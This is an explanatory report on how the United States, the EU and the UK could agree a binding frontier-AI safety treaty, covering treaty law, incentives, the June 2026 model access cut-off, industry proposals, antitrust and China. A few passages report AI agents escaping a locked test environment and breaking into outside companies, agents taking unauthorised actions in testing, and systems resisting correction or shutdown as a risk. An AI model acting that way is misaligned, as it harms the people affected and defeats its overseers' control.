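# Binding international safety standards for frontier AI among the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

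## What a binding standard is and where the three jurisdictions stand

A binding international safety standard for frontier AI would be a treaty rule that governments promise one another to impose on developers of the most capable AI systems. No treaty contains one yet. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all signed the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but it sets out general principles. The three jurisdictions matter because American companies build most of the leading models, the EU has detailed law on them, and the UK has a well-established government institute for testing them.

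"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and carrying out everyday tasks on a computer. The models that qualify as frontier change every few months, so laws usually define the group by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

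A safety standard is a stated requirement on how a developer assesses, limits, tests and reports a model's severe risks. It must be specific enough for others to tell whether a company has complied. "Before release, the developer shall test whether the model can help an untrained person to culture a dangerous virus, and shall send the results to the authority" meets this test, while "Developers should act responsibly" is too vague. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This claim concerns feasibility and leaves open whether governments would agree to such rules.

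Three risks dominate the discussion. The first is that a model can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, which gives unskilled attackers new abilities and lets skilled ones work faster. In November 2025, the developer Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in an espionage campaign. The second is that a model might guide someone through making or spreading a pathogen. The third is loss of human control, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and resists correction or shutdown. Cyberattacks are already happening, but evidence for the worst forms of the other two risks still comes from forecasts and laboratory tests. All three risks cross borders, since a model trained in California can have users in Berlin and Leeds the day it is released.

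### What makes an agreement binding

The rules on what counts as a treaty come mainly from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A "compact" or an "accord" can therefore be a treaty, and a solemn declaration can lack that status. The test is whether the governments meant to create obligations in international law. Lawyers look for signs of this in the text, such as "shall" in place of "intend to", a clause on entry into force, or a procedure for settling disputes.

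Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A signatory of an AI safety treaty would not yet have to run the treaty's tests, but if it passed a law forbidding its developers to show test results to foreign authorities, the other signatories could fairly complain. A signatory can easily end this duty. In 2002 the United States, which had signed the statute of the International Criminal Court, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature.

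Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their own law as an excuse for not doing so. If a parliament refused to pass the necessary statute, or a court struck it down, the state would still be in breach of the treaty. Article 46 makes one exception, for consent that manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties.

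In 1991 the European Commission made an agreement with the US government on competition law. France objected that the Commission had no power to make it, and in 1994 the Court of Justice agreed and annulled the Commission's act. The Court nevertheless said that the agreement bound the European Community, which could be liable internationally if the Commission did not carry it out.

### How the rules reach the United States and the European Union

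Of the three, only the UK is a party to the Vienna Convention. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook for judges, quotes the State Department as saying that the United States signed on 24 April 1970, that the Senate has not consented, and that the government considers "many of the provisions" to be customary international law. Such law binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. President Nixon's request for consent, in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), has gone unanswered for 55 years. Legal guidance from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, goes a little further, saying that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom.

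The EU cannot join the Convention because it covers only treaties between states. A 1986 convention extends the rules to international organisations, but it needs 35 states to enter into force and had 34 in October 2026. Customary law applies instead here too. Rosas, then a judge of the European Court of Justice but writing in a personal capacity, explains in *The European Court of Justice and Public International Law* (2018) that the EU must respect customary law as well as its own agreements. When someone challenges an EU act on the basis of custom, however, the court looks only for "manifest errors of assessment", because customary rules are less precise than treaty clauses.

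The EU's courts have given even the interim duty some force. In 1997 the Court of First Instance annulled a tariff on Austrian gearboxes that the Council had imposed days before a trade agreement forbidding it took effect. *The Use of International Treaty Law by the Court of Justice* (Odermatt, 2015) cites a commentary that reads the judgment as applying good faith in general. The paper also argues that the Court of Justice often gives the Vienna rules a "European" meaning of its own, so an American negotiator might reasonably want the important terms defined in the treaty itself.

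The Convention would not apply as a treaty between any two of the three jurisdictions, because every pair includes at least one non-party. This hardly matters for Articles 26 and 27, since nobody seriously disputes that they state customary international law. The exact reach of Article 18 is less certain.

### The life of a treaty

Suppose the three begin talks in 2027 on a "Frontier Model Safety Convention". The negotiators need authority from their governments. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it because of their office, while other delegates normally carry a document called "full powers". Getting this far may be the hardest step. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. An agreement among three allies would require much less than a global one,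 though it would compete for the same political attention.

When all three accept the wording, they adopt the text and authenticate it, often by initialling it. They then sign it. Governments may agree that signature alone binds them, and often do for minor agreements. But if a treaty imposed duties on some of the world's most valuable companies, they would almost certainly sign it subject to ratification, so signature would create only the interim duty in Article 18.

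A government could also try to sign or ratify with a reservation, a statement that exempts it from part of the treaty. Under Article 20, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state joined on condition that the whole text applied to all. A three-party safety treaty seems to meet this condition. The drafters could avoid argument by prohibiting reservations.

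Ratification, strictly speaking, is the international act by which a government tells the other parties to a treaty that it agrees to be bound, usually by depositing a document with a designated custodian. People often use the word for a legislature's approval, but any approval that domestic law requires comes before ratification. Those requirements differ greatly among the three jurisdictions.

The treaty enters into force on the terms set in its text. If it sets none, Article 24 requires the consent of all the negotiating states, which would give each of the three a veto. The drafters could instead require the consent of only two. The EU and the UK could then start without the United States, but most of the leading developers would be outside their territory. Article 25 allows the parties to apply some or all of the treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

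A treaty of this sort binds governments, and it would affect developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind only through domestic law. In the UK, Parliament would have to legislate. In the EU, according to Rosas, an agreement that the Union concludes becomes part of its legal order and ranks above ordinary legislation, so judges would have to read the AI Act in line with it as far as possible. In the United States, the domestic effect depends on the agreement's form and wording.

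An agreed treaty can go decades without entering into force. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years after adoption, and its 1986 follow-up is still not in force after forty. Both required 35 states to join, so they are poor guides to how quickly a pact among three parties could take effect.

### Treaties and their alternatives

Governments have quicker ways to act. They can make a political commitment, which is a declaration that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, the United States, the EU, the UK, China and others acknowledged the risks of frontier AI. Governments can also use technical standards, which set out in detail how to do something and come from bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each jurisdiction can also legislate alone.

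| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states and organisations that accept it | The other parties, by the means the treaty and international law allow; domestic courts where domestic law lets them | Usually years, unless the text provides a quicker route for technical annexes |
| Political commitment | Nobody in law | Nobody in law; critics, voters and partners can apply pressure | As fast as the signatories can agree, sometimes weeks |
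| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Whoever enforces that law or contract | Often two or three years for a formal international standard |
| Domestic statute | People and companies within its reach | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Months to years; the EU's AI Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force |

Treaties are slow to change because, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If two parties adopted new testing rules and the third kept the old ones, the three would no longer share a standard. This is a serious weakness for a technology that changes within months, so drafters often keep lasting duties in the treaty and put technical detail somewhere easier to revise.

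The instruments can also build on one another. A statute can require companies to follow a technical standard, a treaty can oblige governments to pass such a statute, and governments sometimes develop a political commitment into a treaty.

### Where the three stand in December 2026

At federal level the United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the White House unveiled a safety accord with technology companies. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and that federal legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating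 them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In early December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the published deadlines do not specify how strict the internal standards must be. Even if its language were mandatory, the accord could not be a treaty, because companies cannot conclude treaties with governments. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their makers. California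 and New York have gone further by passing statutes on frontier developers.

The European Union has binding rules. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, have heavier duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers, and the Commission can fine them. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including American companies. It is still the EU's own law, and the EU can amend it without the agreement of the United States or the United Kingdom.

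The United Kingdom has expertise in AI safety but little power to compel developers. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it depends on developers' cooperation because no dedicated AI statute gives it a right of access. Existing regulators apply general law, such as data protection law, within their own fields. The government is more ambitious abroad. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

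### Standards and caps

A treaty could also limit the pace of AI development through a cap or a pause. A cap forbids any model beyond a stated limit, however careful its developer. A pause forbids the training of new frontier models for a time. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A safety standard, by contrast, lets a developer build any model that meets its requirements.

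The same compute threshold can be used in a cap or a standard. A rule that no party shall permit the training of a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP is a cap, while a rule that developers must complete specified tests before releasing such a model is a standard. The distinction is less clear when the tests are very hard, because a rule against releasing a model that fails works as a cap for as long as every model fails.

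If only these three parties accepted a cap on computation, they would hold back their own developers while China's carried on. A serious cap would therefore have to include China and would need a reliable way to measure everyone's computation. Common tests take a developer time and money, but they do not require it to give up the model, and three governments can adopt them without waiting for a fourth to join. The treaty discussed below is one that sets safety standards.

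## What each side would gain and what it would give up

Even cheap tests cost something, and a government that imposes them alone bears that cost while foreign companies may gain business. A simple game shows how a treaty might help. Two jurisdictions, A and B, each choose strict or lax safety rules without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs represent everything a government cares about, from safety to tax revenue, and the numbers are only illustrative.

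| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | A 2, B 2 | A −3, B 5 |
| A lax | A 5, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B adopts strict rules, A gets 2 from strict rules and 5 from lax ones, because with lax rules its developers release sooner and win B's customers. If B adopts lax rules, A gets 0 from lax rules and −3 from strict ones, because with strict rules it loses business and still faces the dangers of B's models. A does better with lax rules whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted strict rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies themselves.

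A treaty could impose a penalty of 4 on a party that is lax while the other is strict. The lax party would then get 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 2 it would get if both were strict, so neither party would gain by abandoning joint strictness. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. But joint laxity would also remain stable, because no penalty applies when both are lax, and a party that turned strict alone would fall from 0 to −3.

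The outcome then depends on what each party expects. If A puts the chance that B will be strict at p, strict rules give A an average of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, while lax rules give it p. Strict rules are the better choice only if p is above 3/4. Negotiators can raise p by starting everyone's duties on the same day, after all have ratified. They could also give the penalty to the strict party, which would then get −3 + 4 = 1 from being strict alone. That is more than the 0 it would get if both were lax, so strict rules would be the better choice whatever the other party did, provided that the lax party actually paid the penalty.

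Real governments also choose more than once. Suppose A and B choose every year, and each responds to a single lax year by the other by staying lax permanently. A party that goes lax first gets 5 that year and 0 every year after, while each party gets 2 a year if both stay strict. Even without a penalty, staying strict is the better choice if each party values next year's payoff at least 60% as much as this year's. This reasoning fails if a one-year lead in AI would decide the contest permanently.

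The most important fact the game omits is that most frontier developers are American. The EU and the UK have few such companies, so they gain little from lax rules, and the EU has already chosen strict ones. The United States would get most of the profit from lax rules and bear most of the cost of strict ones. If Europe is going to be strict anyway, Washington gets 5 from lax rules and 2 from strict ones, so its allies must find rewards or penalties worth more than 3 to change its choice. Washington may also think the risks are smaller than these numbers imply, in which case joint strict rules are worth less than 2 to it. The treaty would therefore have to be a trade in which each side offers something the others want.

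### What each side has to offer

The United States has the developers and the computers. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the country has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including the EU and the UK. The US government can also decide which foreigners may use American models, a power it used in June 2026.

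The EU's main asset is its market of about 450 million people. An American developer can escape the AI Act only by giving up European customers. Europe also makes equipment that the chip industry needs. The Dutch company ASML is the leading producer of high-end lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and German firms such as Zeiss and Trumpf make parts for them. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) recounts how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting these machines to China, against ASML's wishes.

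This equipment works better as an offer than as a threat. Refusing to supply the makers of American chips would also hurt European firms, but the United States needs European help to keep the machines from China. The EU cannot easily promise that help, because national governments grant the export licences and, as Calcara and Meyers note, they disagree about China.

The United States has its own reasons to want European cooperation. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared forms of cooperation across four scenarios that varied in how openly developers share advanced models and where the economic value of AI ends up. Two efforts were likely to benefit the United States in all four: making tests and standards work across borders, and securing the supply of lithography equipment. The finding is a judgement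 about scenarios, but it suggests that the United States has a self-interested reason to support common testing.

Britain would contribute its skill in testing. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the institute more capable overall than its American counterpart, CAISI.

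Yet the institute needs models to test. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, who called any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so one missed model does not prove a change of policy. A treaty could give the institute a legal right to the access that companies now grant voluntarily.

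### The June 2026 access episode

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. The government cited national security, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

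Anthropic complied with the directive but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

Being US allies did not protect Britain or the EU from the export controls on Anthropic. Downing Street asked for a British exemption, and the White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". ENISA, the EU's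 cybersecurity agency, lost access to Mythos 5 within days of negotiating it. Brussels had to hold talks with the White House to get it back, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes.

Many European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collects their reactions. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that others can unplug a nation that depends on them for technology. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, instead called for cooperation on frontier AI, according to Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*.

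The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Anthropic said it could again supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

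Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington meant the order as a "kill switch" against its allies. American users lost access too, which supports that reading. But an ally that plans its hospitals or cyber defences around a model has to worry about what Washington can do as well as what it intends. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, thinks the United States damaged itself. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance, and recalls that foreign customers began looking for alternatives and remained distrustful for years. By 2026, 46 countries were paying for some 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

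The episode gives the allies a strong reason to want a treaty and gives Washington something to offer them. An access clause could require notice, reasons and consultation before a cut-off. But any American government would probably insist on a national security exception, and a broad one would have allowed the June order.

| Party | What it would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One set of tests for its developers in three markets; help in keeping chip-making equipment from China; more trust in American models | Freedom to relax its own rules; some freedom to cut off allies without warning |
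| European Union | More secure access to frontier models; a say in how the United States tests them | Freedom to rewrite its frontier rules alone |
| United Kingdom | A legal right for UK AISI to test models; more secure access | Freedom to attract developers with lighter rules |

### Why developers ask for common rules

A company faces the same problem as a government in the game. If it tests for an extra month and its competitors do not, it loses sales without making the industry much safer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described this problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"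 on every company and country. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown, should one become necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

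Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had by then each published a plan for regulation, and Constantin (2026) compares the plans in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. A treaty among the United States, the EU and the UK would suit outside testing better than American leadership, since the EU would be unlikely to accept that leadership without a say of its own.

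The executives differ over how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's weaker plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. An understaffed agency would therefore do little more to restrain a careless developer than having no agency.

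In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would also limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

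Antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing on all this among themselves. It forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition, and a joint promise to release products more slowly looks like one. Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly welcomed Amodei's first essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions. The four want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

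Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. Other remedies would not require a new law. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests that the two federal antitrust agencies issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, they would weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition rather than treat it as illegal regardless of its benefits.

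A treaty would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not making a deal with its rivals. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An American waiver would not bind the competition authorities in Brussels or London, so companies that operate in all three places have a reason to prefer rules that all three governments have adopted.

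### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect that the large developers want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would "cement the company's own market dominance". A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a testing programme that cost $20 million a year, but the same programme could bankrupt a start-up.

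The usual reply is that the start-up would not be covered. The three executives' plans apply only to the most powerful models, and a company that can pay to train one can generally pay to test it. This is a good answer if the threshold rises as computation gets cheaper, but a fixed threshold would cover more and more small developers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This argument addresses the fear that regulation would cause stagnation better than the fear that it would entrench established companies. Aviation thrives, for example, but Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners.

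Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf objects that the industry might end up policing itself, which supports having governments write the rules and run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

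### Would a treaty hand the lead to China?

The most serious objection is that if the United States, the EU and the UK slow their developers and China does not, Chinese companies could take the lead, leaving all three with less safety and less power than before. This argument already influences American policy. In May 2026, President Trump delayed an order for a purely voluntary reporting system, saying that he did not want to threaten the country's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

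The best American models have a small lead, of some months, over the best Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but cites reports that they can do most of what Fable 5 does. Those reports are not measurements, and the gap in months can vary by task. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China, according to the UN panel's figures.

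American limits on selling advanced chips to China help preserve that advantage. A senior Anthropic representative, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them is the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the difference in computing power makes the claim plausible.

Washington has not applied the limits consistently, as Calcara and Meyers show. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. It allowed the sales again that summer, reportedly for a 15% fee. In December the president said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25% fee. Chinese firms have also obtained restricted chips through third countries. The US government can hardly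 argue that a few weeks of safety tests would endanger its lead when it is willing to let its rival buy such chips for a fee.

During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move in the November essay. A hotline lets the two governments discuss accidents but does not commit either to common tests.

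In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that supporters of this objection rarely specify which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much or for how long. They also rarely explain how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance, which also depends on energy, manufacturing and alliances. This criticism weakens the claim that any month of delay would be a disaster, but it does not show that a long delay would be harmless. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

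Defenders of a treaty can answer that safety standards need not delay developers much. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release; an earlier version reportedly set the limit at 90. If the American lead were six months, a 30-day wait would use up a sixth of it and a 90-day wait half. These fractions overstate the loss, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one. Chatham House criticises controls just before release because they do not slow the frontier. That limits their value for safety, but it also limits how far they would set the United States back in the race with China. This argument does not apply to Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI-driven development, which would slow research itself.

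A treaty could also make its more burdensome duties conditional on what happens outside it. Testing and incident reporting might apply from the start, while any duty that delayed training would begin only when China accepted an equivalent one. Alternatively, the parties could suspend a duty if a developer outside the treaty came within an agreed distance of the frontier. China would then know that its restraint could secure restraint from the parties. But someone would have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and a government that had tired of the treaty would be tempted to say that an outside developer was close enough to justify suspending a duty.

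Another answer is to start with a small club and admit others later. In April 2026, Calcara and Meyers judged a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible, but they think a club of the EU, the United States and other democracies could work in future. The German Marshall Fund proposes a coalition of countries that control essential parts of the AI supply chain, with common rules on safety and access to models. Members could offer access to newcomers that adopt the standards.

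This inducement would work better on countries that depend on American models than on China, which has its own. China is also building a rival group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by July 2026. A Western treaty that looked like an attempt to contain China would give Beijing little reason to join, so the founders would do better to include open terms of admission from the start.

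## How the United States can bind itself

Most frontier developers are American, so much depends on what a president needs from Congress to join a safety agreement. American law uses "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, usually only for an agreement that two thirds of the Senate has approved. Kirgis (1997) noted in *International Agreements and U.S. Law* that this double meaning confuses the media and others.

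Lawyers call a binding international agreement approved by the Senate an Article II treaty, after the part of the Constitution that provides for it. All other binding agreements are executive agreements, which make up more than 90% of the total, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). The estimate does not separate the different kinds of executive agreement, and for a long time the public record was a poor source for doing so. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* recounts earlier research which found that the State Department had not published most executive agreements, and that the government's claims of legal authority were "often debatable and sometimes highly doubtful".

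### The four routes

| Route | Who must agree | Example | How a later government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Migratory birds treaty with Britain, 1916 | The president gives notice to leave, or Congress passes a conflicting statute |
| Agreement approved by statute | The president and both houses, after the negotiators finish | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, approved in 2020 | The president gives notice, but the statute stands until Congress repeals it |
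| Agreement authorised in advance by statute | Both houses when they grant the power, then the executive alone | Insurance agreement with the EU, 2017 | The president gives notice, or Congress repeals the power |
| Agreement on the president's own powers | The president | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 | The next president gives notice |

A conflicting statute changes only what American courts will enforce, and the United States would still be in breach towards its partners.

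The president's officials negotiate and sign an Article II treaty, and the president then sends it to the Senate. The Senate can attach reservations, as well as understandings that fix the meaning of a clause. The president must accept these conditions or give up ratification. If a three-party AI treaty prohibited reservations, senators would lose most of this freedom, and some might vote against it.

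If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the number needed. The convention was modelled partly on American law and had the support of several prominent Republicans.

In July 1997 the Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. That December negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits for rich countries only. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It entered into force in 2005 without the United States. China was among the countries exempt from the limits, so senators could raise almost the same objection to AI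 rules that China had not accepted.

The president can instead ask Congress to approve a finished agreement by ordinary statute. Passing a statute formally takes a simple majority in each house, but opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The president then needs seven fewer senators than for an Article II treaty, but also needs a majority in the House. The disabilities convention's 61 votes in the Senate would have been enough to end debate. Congress has adopted rules that forbid amendments and limit debate on some trade agreements, and it could do the same for an AI agreement.

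Scholars have long disagreed about whether a statute can always replace the Senate's two-thirds vote, and the Congressional Research Service reports that no court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that a statute had become a complete alternative, and Laurence Tribe answered that significant agreements still needed the two-thirds vote. John Yoo takes a middle position, arguing that a statute is enough for matters Congress can regulate anyway, such as foreign commerce, but that arms control needs a treaty. Test requirements for products that American companies sell abroad look like commerce, but a cap on training or a duty to withhold militarily useful models looks more like arms control and would give senators a better case for demanding a two-thirds vote.

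Congress can also authorize agreements before anyone negotiates them. It first did so in 1792, when it let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices. Members vote once on the subject and limits of the agreements, and officials can then conclude several without returning for approval. This would suit a technology that changes every few months, but members would have to trust negotiators with a text that does not yet exist.

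An agreement can also rest on the president's constitutional powers alone. The Supreme Court has upheld several such agreements that settled financial claims between countries. Where the president's authority is unclear, judges look at what Congress has done. Opposition from Congress leaves presidential power at what Justice Robert Jackson called its "lowest ebb", while silence or tacit approval helps the president.

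Some scholars, including Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argue that a president needs no specific authority for an international agreement if existing law allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration defended an agreement against counterfeit goods partly on this ground. Critics reply that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, an earlier treaty or an Act of Congress.

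If Koh is right, a president could promise today, without a new law, that CAISI would share test results with UK AISI and the AI Office as far as its contracts with developers allow. The president could also promise to consult the United Kingdom and the European Union before issuing another order like the one that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But no federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and a president cannot create that duty by signing an agreement. The president's own powers might therefore be enough for the access that Europe wants, but not for the common standards.

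### What Congress must be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the international agreements it concludes without Senate approval. For fifty years the executive held that the Act did not cover non-binding instruments, which include most of what governments have so far agreed on AI. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee report *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* called the old Act "highly-limited and long-outdated". Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023.

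The State Department (2023) then issued rules extending the reporting and publication duties to "qualifying non-binding" instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The department must now report to Congress monthly and state the legal authority for each binding agreement.

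Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would probably qualify if the United States joined it. The White House accord of September 2026 probably does not, because its other signatories are American companies. Under the regulations, which CustomsMobile republishes, an agreement remains valid and in force even if officials broke the reporting rules, and nobody can sue over the breach.
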